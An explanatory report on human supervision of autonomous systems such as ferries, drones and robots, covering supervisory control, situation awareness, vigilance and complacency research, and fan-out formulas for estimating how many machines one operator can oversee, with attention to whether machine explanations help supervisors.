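# Explanation and the human supervision of autonomous systems

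## What a human supervisor does, and why explanations are expected to help

In human supervision of autonomous systems, a person watches machines that act on their own and steps in when something goes wrong. The machines may be ships, drones, driverless cars or software agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little guidance). The supervisor may sit beside the machine or hundreds of kilometres away, and may look after one machine or a dozen. Engineers and psychologists have studied such arrangements since at least the 1960s. A recurring difficulty is that a supervisor who no longer does the work may not know why the machine acts as it does. A popular remedy is to have the machine give an explanation, meaning an account of why it chose an action. Whether explanations help depends on what the supervisor's job consists of.

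### Supervisory control

This arrangement is called *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop. A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting, like a thermostat's. The broad sense also includes computers that only condense data into a display, or that turn a general command into detailed actions without feedback. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who in both cases sees and acts only through the computer.

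The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff work out the details and send back summaries. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the human's part as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis of problems as a separate activity. The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

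Ferries are a more demanding example. Four electric ferries under construction for the Norwegian company Fjord1 will each carry 120 cars and 399 passengers between Lavik and Oppedal, north of Bergen. In August the shipyard was behind schedule and delivery was expected in the autumn, according to Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026). Shippax's *Steel cut ceremony marked the start of production* describes plans for automatic crossing and docking in 2027, autonomous navigation in 2028, and a control centre on land from which staff can monitor the ferries and possibly steer them.

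Suppose, going somewhat beyond those plans, that one operator ashore watches several such ferries. Each ferry's software detects other vessels and proposes manoeuvres to avoid collisions, which the operator can approve or override. A tug approaches from one ferry's starboard side, and the software proposes a turn to starboard to pass behind it. That is normally correct, but this tug is pulling a barge on a 300-metre line, and a ferry that passes close behind the tug will run across the line.

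The operator's job at such a moment has four steps:

1. **Notice** that a situation needs attention.
2. **Understand** what the ferry is doing and why.
3. **Judge** whether the manoeuvre is right.
4. **Intervene** if it is wrong, in time for the intervention to matter.

Others divide the job in similar ways. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 people with experience of unmanned aircraft and boats and sorted the supervisor's tasks into monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, included a similar list in its first code for autonomous ships, adopted in May 2026. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), crew, aboard or remote, should be able to interpret the system's outputs,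 supervise it, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override. The code took effect on 1 July, but Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) notes that it covers cargo ships and is voluntary for now, so it would not bind a passenger ferry.

### In, on and out of the loop

The operator's power depends on what happens when she does nothing. If the ferry waits for her approval before it turns, she is *in the loop*. If the ferry turns unless she stops it, she is *on the loop*. If she can neither approve nor stop the turn, she is *out of the loop*. Cook and Smallman use the older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" for arrangements close to the first two. In their version of management by exception, the user has only a limited time to object.

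Much of this vocabulary is now used more loosely in debates about weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) writes that "in the loop" generally means some direct human involvement and "on the loop" means human oversight of an otherwise automated process. The article also cites a stricter Human Rights Watch definition, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human supervisor, if the supervision is so limited that people are effectively out of the loop.

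The labels mean little unless it is clear which loop they refer to. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, describes a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft and fires a radar-guided missile, which then steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, the ferry operator may approve every avoidance manoeuvre but have no say in the hundreds of small rudder corrections that carry it out.

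*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) distinguishes two reasons organisations keep a person in these positions. A person can spot misbehaviour and correct it, and can answer for the harm if the system misbehaves anyway. Shipping's new code includes the second reason. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. An operator who cannot tell a good manoeuvre from a bad one can still be blamed for harm, despite being unable to recognise the mistakes that need correcting.

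### Situation awareness and mental workload

*Situation awareness* is the usual name for what the operator needs to know. The most widely used account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. *Perception* is registering what is there. The operator sees two echoes on the radar display, one 300 metres behind the other. *Comprehension* is understanding what the elements mean together. She recognises that the front echo is a tug and the rear one is its barge. *Projection* is predicting what comes next. She predicts that the turning ferry will reach the line between them in two minutes. An operator can have the first level without the other two, but perception alone would not help her here.

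Critics have complained that the concept of situation awareness easily becomes circular. After an accident, investigators say the operator lost situation awareness, and their evidence is that the operator did the wrong thing. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by measuring awareness separately from performance. They stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where the other vessels are, what they are doing and where they will be in a minute.

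Staying aware takes effort. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use several indirect measures, each of which misses something.

The best-known measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers then average the ratings, sometimes after weighting each scale by how much it mattered to the person. The questionnaire is cheap to run and picks up strain that does not show in behaviour. But a single score for an hour's watch can hide two frantic minutes among fifty-eight quiet ones. The score also depends on what people noticed, so an operator who missed the barge altogether may honestly report a low workload.

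A *secondary task* measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. The operator watches the ferries and also presses a key whenever a small light comes on. Slower key presses suggest that watching the ferries leaves less capacity to spare. However, the extra task adds to the workload, and people differ in how much attention they take from the main task to do it. It can also draw on the wrong kind of capacity. Both the light and the radar require the operator to look at them, so the key presses may hardly reflect the effort of working out a vessel's intentions.

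*Response time*, the delay between a proposal and the operator's decision, can be measured without giving the operator an extra task. It is also the easiest measure to misread, because a two-second approval may mean that the display made the situation clear or that the operator did not check.

*Physiological signals* such as pupil size, variation in heart rate and the brain's electrical activity can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator. But pupils also widen when a screen dims, and an alarm raises the heart rate whether or not the operator then thinks about it. At best, the signals show that the operator is working harder, but not on what. An operator puzzling over a confusing display can produce the same trace as one catching an error.

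For these reasons, a finding that a display "reduces workload" means little unless the reader also knows which measure changed and whether decisions got better or worse.

### Right and wrong decisions

The operator can accept or refuse a proposal, and the proposal can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. If the tug has no barge, the turn is right. Approving it is a *hit*, and refusing it rejects a good manoeuvre. If the tug has a barge, the turn is wrong. Refusing it is a *correct rejection*, and approving it is an error of *over-reliance*, which means accepting the machine's proposals when they are wrong.

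Hits and correct rejections have to be counted separately, because overall accuracy can favour a supervisor who contributes nothing. If 95 of every 100 proposals are right, an operator who approves everything without looking makes 95 correct decisions. A more careful operator who refuses four of the five dangerous manoeuvres, but also ten good ones, makes 85 hits and four correct rejections, or 89 correct decisions. The better the machine, the more overall accuracy overstates the contribution of a supervisor who approves everything, and the fewer chances there are to see whether anyone is checking.

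Sheridan and Hennessy stress that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real reliability. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time checking everything it does. People can also rely on a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy's report cites a 1982 experiment by Wood in which relative novices, offered an algorithm to do a task for them, sometimes chose it even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

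### Supervision complexity

An operator can handle one ferry, one tug and one proposal. The job becomes harder as the ferries decide more by themselves, because the operator has more to reconstruct when she is called on. It also becomes harder with each ferry added, and when the ferries affect one another, so that a turn by one forces the next to slow down. *Supervision complexity* is a convenient label, though not a settled technical term, for how the mental demands on a supervisor increase with the autonomy, number and interdependence of the machines.

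There is already pressure to give each supervisor more machines. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes three ships that sail without a chief engineer on board because one engineer ashore oversees all three. In the fleet system that SINTEF and its partners are developing, shore crews normally see only the most critical information about each vessel. When a ship has trouble, the system alerts the crew and switches their screens to a full view. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over responsibility.

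The ideas behind supervision complexity are old. Sheridan and Hennessy held that a supervisory system's complexity rises with the number of subsystems, the levels of control above them, the delay before information arrives, the uncertainty in how the parts relate, and the coupling between them. They conjectured that the complexity an operator *feels*, and hence her load, depends on how many mental translations she must make, such as from a signal on a screen to what it stands for. They also doubted that anyone could define complexity without referring to the setting and what the people in it already know. That doubt seems sound and is a reason not to expect a single number for supervision complexity.

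Machine-learning theory has a measure called "supervision complexity", but it is unrelated to human oversight. The "supervision" is the teaching signal in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) defines the supervision complexity of a set of training targets as YᵀK⁻¹Y, where Y lists the targets and K is a matrix of how similar the training examples are to one another, as measured using the student model. Roughly, a low value means that the targets are easy for the student to learn.

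### The argument for explanation

The field's basic texts already express the hope that machines could ease the supervisor's work by accounting for their own behavior. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. They wanted systems to give the supervisor only the information a decision requires, in the most understandable form. For operators who could not cope with the detail, they suggested an intermediary, "an honest and trustworthy broker". Sheridan lists "explication of intention" as a component of trust in a machine. Some of these proposals concern transparency, which means showing what a system perceives, is doing and intends to do. An explanation also gives the reason the system chose a particular action.

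Spelled out, the case for explanation rests on four premises:

1. Supervisors fail mainly because they do not understand the machine.
2. An explanation supplies that understanding for less effort than working it out unaided.
3. Supervisors use the explanation to tell right actions from wrong ones.
4. The explanation is true to what the system did.

The ferry example fits the argument. The operator is about to approve the turn because she does not know how the software has interpreted the scene, which is the failure described in the first premise. A line of text appears beside the proposal: the ferry will pass behind vessel A, and vessel B is separate traffic. She reads it in a few seconds, whereas comparing tracks and sensor data might have taken a minute she did not have. She recognises vessel B as the barge, realises from the explanation that the software has missed the towline, and correctly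 refuses the turn.

Each premise could fail while the others held. The operator might understand the software well but have been looking at another ferry when the proposal came up. The text might take longer to understand than the radar picture. She might read it and approve the turn because the technical language reassured her. Or a separate program might have written the line about vessel B to fit a manoeuvre that the navigation software chose for other reasons, so she would be checking reasons that played no part in the decision.

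## Why reliable automation is hard to watch

Research on process plants, cockpits and radar rooms suggests that supervisors fail for several reasons besides not understanding the machine, most of which become more serious as the machine improves. The case for explanation rests on the premise that lack of understanding is the main reason.

### The tasks left over

The classic text is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call for help when it is not.

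Taking over depends on skills that automation weakens. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. Novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people acquire and keep it by acting and seeing what happens. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual. A ferry operator who has approved turns for two years might have to steer clear of a towline by hand in a strong current. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

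The machine's decisions are also hard to check. A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". That seems too strong for the ferry, whose operator may recognise a tow that the software does not. The description fits better where the software has all the evidence the person has and uses it better.

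### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces research on long watches to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his clock test, people watched a pointer step around a dial for more than two hours and had to report its occasional double steps. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

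Bainbridge inferred from such studies that people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm should monitor for unlikely faults, but this leaves open who would notice if the alarm broke. Some plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

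*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Since the early 1960s, researchers have distinguished two ways detection can decline. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, which is a loss of *sensitivity*. Or they may want stronger evidence before they report anything, which is a stricter *criterion*. A tired ferry operator might no longer notice that the barge keeps exactly the tug's course, or might notice but not act. A clearer display could help with the first problem but would do less for an operator who has seen something odd and decided not to act.

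### Rare errors

The signals in vigilance experiments are usually brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners look at images that stay in view until they choose to move on. Their work is closer to that of a ferry operator with a proposal waiting on the screen, and they also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears.

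The effect can be large. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in a tenth of trials or fewer. Professionals are also affected, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners, along with drivers, as examples. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target.

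People miss rare targets partly out of habit. Those who almost always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have found the target in front of them. Their minds also wander, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to this. In the study, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and the researchers examined how often their minds wandered.

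*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempts to reduce this problem, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only method that improved detection was to include short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. Bainbridge warned against a cruder version for automated plants, making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

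The ferry operator may have a harder job than baggage screeners. Screeners search a picture and have some idea of what a weapon looks like, but the operator has to judge manoeuvres, which can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

### Complacency

In aviation, *complacency* means a failure to stay vigilant that comes from assuming, without good reason, that all is well. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) measured its effects with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The computer missed some of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and the participants, who knew it was imperfect, had to catch those themselves.

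For one group the computer's reliability stayed constant: it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group its reliability alternated between the two levels. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the second group caught more of the faults that the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the first group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but did not catch up.

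Within the constant group, whether the computer caught 56% or 88% of faults made no significant difference. Unchanging performance seems to have made people check less carefully, whether it was good or mediocre. This doesn't quite fit the idea that people monitor more reliable machines less well, although an experiment this small could have missed a moderate difference. Both rates are also far below what anyone would accept on a ferry. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem at 99% reliability or more, but did not test that.

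The result also depended on participants having other tasks. The researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, detection was very efficient and the computer's reliability did not affect it. Some apparent complacency may therefore be a reasonable decision to attend to other tasks. An operator ashore will often have other tasks too, particularly if she supervises several ferries.

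### Changes of mode and sudden takeovers

A supervisor can be fully attentive and still be wrong about what the machine is doing. Many automated systems have several *modes* with different rules, and some switch modes without a command. Suppose the ferry's software waits for approval before it turns in open water, but not in docking mode. One foggy morning, it enters docking mode earlier than usual, which moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop without her knowing it. She still expects the ferry to wait for her approval, and it turns while she is studying the radar.

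Automation can also hide a developing fault. If one of the ferry's thrusters gradually loses power, an automatic steering system can keep the ferry on course until it can no longer compensate. The operator discovers the problem only then, and has to deal with all of it at once. For this reason Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, even though engineers often admire systems that degrade gracefully.

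Once the operator knows that she has to act, she needs a picture of the situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The picture they build consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than of readings, and someone who has to take over in seconds doesn't have it.

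In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules, and then made the system fail. Decisions after the failure were slower where situation awareness was poorer. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and the researchers linked it to people's shift from actively doing the task to passively following it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that 30 people benefited most from automated execution of a task while everything worked, but recovered worse from automation failures when they had been taken out of the execution.

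### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level account of situation awareness, combined findings like these into what she calls the *automation conundrum*. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), the conundrum is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to have the information they need and be able to take control.

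Errors quickly become unfamiliar to a supervisor as a machine becomes more reliable. If the machine acts correctly with probability *p* each time, and its errors are independent, the supervisor sees an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) correct actions between errors. For the other columns, we assume that the ferry operator receives 20 proposals per shift.

| Reliability | Correct actions between errors | Average time between errors | Shifts without any error |
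|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | half a shift | 12% |
| 99% | 99 | 5 shifts | 82% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 50 shifts | 98% |

At 99.9% reliability, an operator who works 200 shifts a year encounters about four errors. If she approves one and no harm follows, she may never find out about it or learn from it. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in fog or around unusual vessels, with longer error-free stretches in between.

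If supervisors of machines behave like the people in the baggage-screening task, a more reliable machine still means fewer accidents. Those people missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets were rare, but there were only a fiftieth as many to miss, so they missed about a twelfth as many per thousand bags. The danger is that a company will expect too much of its supervisors. If operators catch 90% of errors in trials, where errors are frequent, the company should not expect them to catch 90% at sea, where errors are rarer.

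### More automation across 18 experiments

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether this trade-off holds as the degree of automation rises. It divided work into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage or covered later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau runs from −1 to +1, and is positive if the measure rose with the degree of automation and negative if it fell.

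With more automation, people performed better in routine operation (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse after a complete breakdown, when they had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). The workload results were mixed. People's ratings of their own workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four; the average was a weak −0.24. Performance on secondary tasks, which indicates spare capacity, improved in three of eight experiments and showed no relation in the other five.

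Situation awareness declined on average (−0.29), but it fell in only five of the 11 experiments that measured it and rose in two. The researchers also counted some errors of over-reliance as evidence of lost awareness, which reintroduces the circularity that critics of the concept complain about.

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured it. Ranks also leave out the size of each effect, so the averages don't show how much worse people performed. The researchers' explanation is still plausible: people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves. A ferry operator who approves or refuses manoeuvres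 that the system has already worked out no longer does that part of the work.

### Monitoring on the ground and in the air

A more recent experiment examined what happens when a supervisor has more to track. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers to monitor a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. Eight vehicles surrounded the car, and 14 drones surrounded the drone at three heights. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three of the others converged on the participant's vehicle at 15 metres per second. Participants then reported how many had approached, where they were and in what order they came.

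Participants received the information through camera views, a vest that vibrated on the part of the body corresponding to the hazard's position, or both. The screens were off when participants used only the vest. Everyone did three trials in each of the six conditions, and after each trial rated their situation awareness and filled in the NASA-TLX.

| Vehicle and display | Situation awareness | Workload |
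|---|---|---|
| Car, screens | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car, vest | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car, both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. The awareness score adds ratings of people's understanding of the situation and their available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation was. With the drone, demand rose and understanding fell, while available attention was slightly higher. Because the score subtracts demand, a more demanding situation lowers it even if understanding and attention stay the same.

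The vest raised awareness with or without the screens, but only the combination significantly improved understanding over screens alone. Workload did not differ significantly between displays, but with 18 people the study had little power to detect a difference, so this result does not establish that the vest adds no workload. The published scores are also people's own ratings, and do not measure whether they reported the hazards correctly.

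This experiment addresses only part of why automation is hard to watch. Every trial contained a hazard and a tone announced it, so participants never had to stay alert through a long uneventful period. The tone also makes the experiment some of the better evidence for the idea that supervisors lack understanding, because participants felt they understood the more complicated scene less well even though the tone had already drawn their attention.

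### Is misunderstanding the main cause?

If the operator who approved the turn across the towline was looking at the screen but mistook the barge for separate traffic, a line of text about how the software had classified the barge might have prevented her mistake. An explanation might also have helped if she was wrong about which mode the ferry was in.

But perhaps she had approved 600 good proposals and pressed the key while thinking about something else, without reading the text on the screen. Or perhaps she refused the turn and then handled the ferry badly because she had not steered one for a year. Explaining the software's reasons would not restore that skill. It is less clear whether an explanation would help if she looked up 40 seconds before the ferry reached the line. Reading it would use some of those seconds, but a short, accurate summary might also be the quickest way for her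 to understand the situation again.

The evidence does not support the claim that supervisors fail *mainly* because they do not understand the machine. Participants in the gauge experiments could catch faults efficiently when they had nothing else to do, so a lack of understanding does not explain why they missed faults when they were busy. None of these studies measures what share of real supervisory failures comes from misunderstanding, inattention, lost skill or lack of time. The shares probably differ a good deal between a quiet control room and a drone in crowded airspace. The claim is most convincing for a supervisor who is already watching and has time to think.

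The causes also overlap. An operator who has not been paying attention will not understand what she sees when she looks up. Complacency is partly a mistaken belief about how reliable the machine is, and the people who saw its reliability vary kept checking. Telling operators when the software tends to fail might have some of the same effect, but that is different from telling them why it made a particular turn.

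Advocates of better displays can reply that a good display also holds attention. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* summarises Endsley's advice to designers, which is to make mode changes highly obvious, to make the system's behaviour understandable and predictable, and to use automation only where necessary so that people stay engaged. The vibrating vest can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. An explanation beside each proposal might also give the operator something to think about before she presses the key.

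Bainbridge doubted that displays would be enough, because operators will not watch them if they think a failure is very unlikely. She also wondered whether people would learn much about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think. An explanation that appears with every proposal can become routine, and people who supervise software agents can catch fewer problems as they work through a long series of approval prompts.

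Much depends on whether the machine can detect that something is wrong. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the simulation program produced both the hazards and the matching vibrations, so the vest could always signal correctly. On the ferry, the software has classified the tug and the barge as two separate vessels, and nothing in its data would set off an alarm or a vibration. Better displays may help a great deal with hazards that the machine detects, but the ferry's software has missed the towline, and the operator will find it only if she looks without being prompted.

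## How the load grows with the number of machines

Checking a ferry that has not called for help takes time, and the operator has less time for these checks with every ferry added. Robotics researchers have tried to use two measurements to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Their formula also gives a rough test of whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read.

### Neglect time and interaction time

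*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, from two average times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably while its supervisor ignores it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to peak performance.

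Suppose each ferry runs well for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention. When she finishes with one ferry, she has 10 minutes before it needs her again, and in that time she can serve 10/2 = 5 others. Counting the first, she can look after six. In general:

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Each ferry takes 2 minutes out of every 12, so six ferries fill the operator's time exactly.

For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each machine can be left alone long enough for the operator to serve all the others. By this test, one ferry that runs well unattended for only 4 minutes would limit the operator to three ferries in total, however little help the others needed.

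Neglect time and interaction time both depend on more than the machine. Neglect time is shorter in cluttered surroundings, where machines get into difficulty sooner, and shorter still if the company demands better performance. Interaction time includes the time the operator spends catching up on what the ferry has been doing, while the situation may still be getting worse.

### Waiting

The formula assumes that the ferries call one after another. In practice two may call at once, and one of them has to wait. A later version, which Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe, adds waiting time (WT):

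Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting includes time in the queue and time when a machine needs help but the operator has not realised it. With an average wait of one minute, the ferry operator's fan-out falls from 6 to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers who introduced this correction found larger reductions, of 36–67% in the estimated number of vehicles per operator.

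The wait also depends on how many ferries there are. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, point out that an operator answering calls from robots is like a clerk serving a queue, so the mathematics of queues applies. The table uses a standard queueing model in which ferries call at random times and some problems take longer than others. The averages are still 10 minutes and 2 minutes.

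| Ferries | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes |

With six ferries, the number the simple formula allows, a ferry waits nearly three minutes on average even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. If she is in the loop, the wait only delays the ferry, but if she is on the loop, the ferry may turn before she has looked.

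Both formulas give upper limits, at least in theory, because they leave the operator no time for breaks, other duties or unprompted checks, and they assume that the machines do not affect one another. The version that includes waiting uses an average delay, which may not reveal a single long delay that matters.

The order in which an operator answers calls for help makes some difference. Sycara and Lewis describe experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots in which operators tended to do better when they could see every robot in trouble, or when the display put the quickest repair first, than when it showed calls one at a time in order of arrival. Some of the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

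### Tests of the formulas

Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas with 12 people, who each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots fetched objects from a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something on video. Warning icons showed which robots needed input.

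Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The researchers concluded that the real fan-out was between four and six.

Neither formula predicted this reliably. The simple formula's estimate rose with the number of robots in the session used for the measurements, and was between four and six only when that session had six or eight robots. The formula that included waiting gave fairly consistent estimates, but they were too low to serve as upper limits, because people exceeded them.

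The main difficulty was that neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots used their spare time to adjust routes that looked odd, so they rarely left a robot alone for long. With eight robots, they left the robots to follow their routes. The robots in larger teams also travelled deeper into the maze, which took longer. Interaction time hardly changed, but as teams grew, participants became worse at choosing which robot to serve next, judged against the researchers' estimate of the best choice.

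Olsen and Wood ran into a similar problem in *Fan-out* when they first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because users redirected robots heading for a dead end and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring *activity time*, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. They then estimated fan-out by giving people 18 robots and counting how many were active on average.

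The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that could plan a route around them. With fewer obstacles in the maze, it rose to 9.1 for the route planners. One person can run more machines when the machines are more capable. But to decide how to staff its control centre, a ferry company would have to test operators with the number of ferries it intends to give them. It cannot work out the staffing by measuring one ferry on a quiet day and putting the result into the formula.

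### What an explanation does to the numbers

The formula is still useful for comparing two displays under the same conditions. An explanation takes time to read but may save the operator time investigating. The next table shows the net effect on fan-out without waiting and on the average wait in the queueing model.

| Net effect of the explanation | Interaction time | Fan-out | Average wait with six ferries |
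|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 30 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 7.7 | 1.5 minutes |
| None | 2 minutes | 6 | 2.8 minutes |
| Adds 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 4.5 minutes |

Small differences in the length of each interaction cause larger differences in the time spent queueing. For example, an explanation that adds half a minute to each interaction adds more than a minute and a half to the average wait.

If neglect time stays the same, an explanation raises fan-out only if it saves more time than it takes to read, averaged across all the proposals it accompanies. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read and saves the operator a one-minute investigation in one case out of five. The average saving is 12 seconds, so fan-out falls slightly. If she could read it in 10 seconds, fan-out would rise slightly. This is one argument for giving explanations only on request.

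Neglect time may change too, and then fan-out rises only if NT/IT rises. The people who kept adjusting their robots' routes might have left the robots alone if they had known the reasons for those routes. Extending the ferries' neglect time from 10 minutes to 13 minutes and 20 seconds would raise fan-out as much as saving 30 seconds per interaction. However, an explanation may also reassure an operator into leaving alone a ferry that is about to cross a towline.

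Fan-out doesn't measure whether the operator's decisions are right. If she approves every proposal after 12 seconds without checking it, the formula gives her a fan-out of 51. Strictly, an interaction should restore the ferry to peak performance, which a careless approval may not do, but timing the interaction doesn't show whether it did. An explanation that raises fan-out is an improvement only if she still catches the bad manoeuvres. Experiments, including some with drone-swarm displays, have measured whether explanations save time in practice.

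The benefit of an explanation also depends on which part of the interaction it shortens. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: monitoring all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving it a command. An explanation could plausibly help with recalling and solving. Monitoring and choosing take longer as machines are added, and an explanation of one ferry's actions does not help the operator decide which of eight ferries to look at.

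Extra text can make that choice harder if it crowds out the overview. In one of Olsen and Wood's tests, a smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze. The estimated effort of each interaction rose by 25–46%, depending on the type of robot, and fan-out for the route planners fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

A simple warning may help a supervisor choose where to look more than an explanation does. Bahodi and colleagues asked novices to watch three or six simulated robots on a map and correct any that strayed from their planned paths. A robot strayed every five seconds whatever the size of the team, so a larger team meant more places to look but no more problems. Without warnings, the 21 people included in the analysis took about 1.2 seconds longer to correct a stray robot when there were six robots than when there were three. With a warning icon in a list beside the map, the difference was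 not statistically significant. But, as with the vibrating vest, the software could always identify where the problem was.

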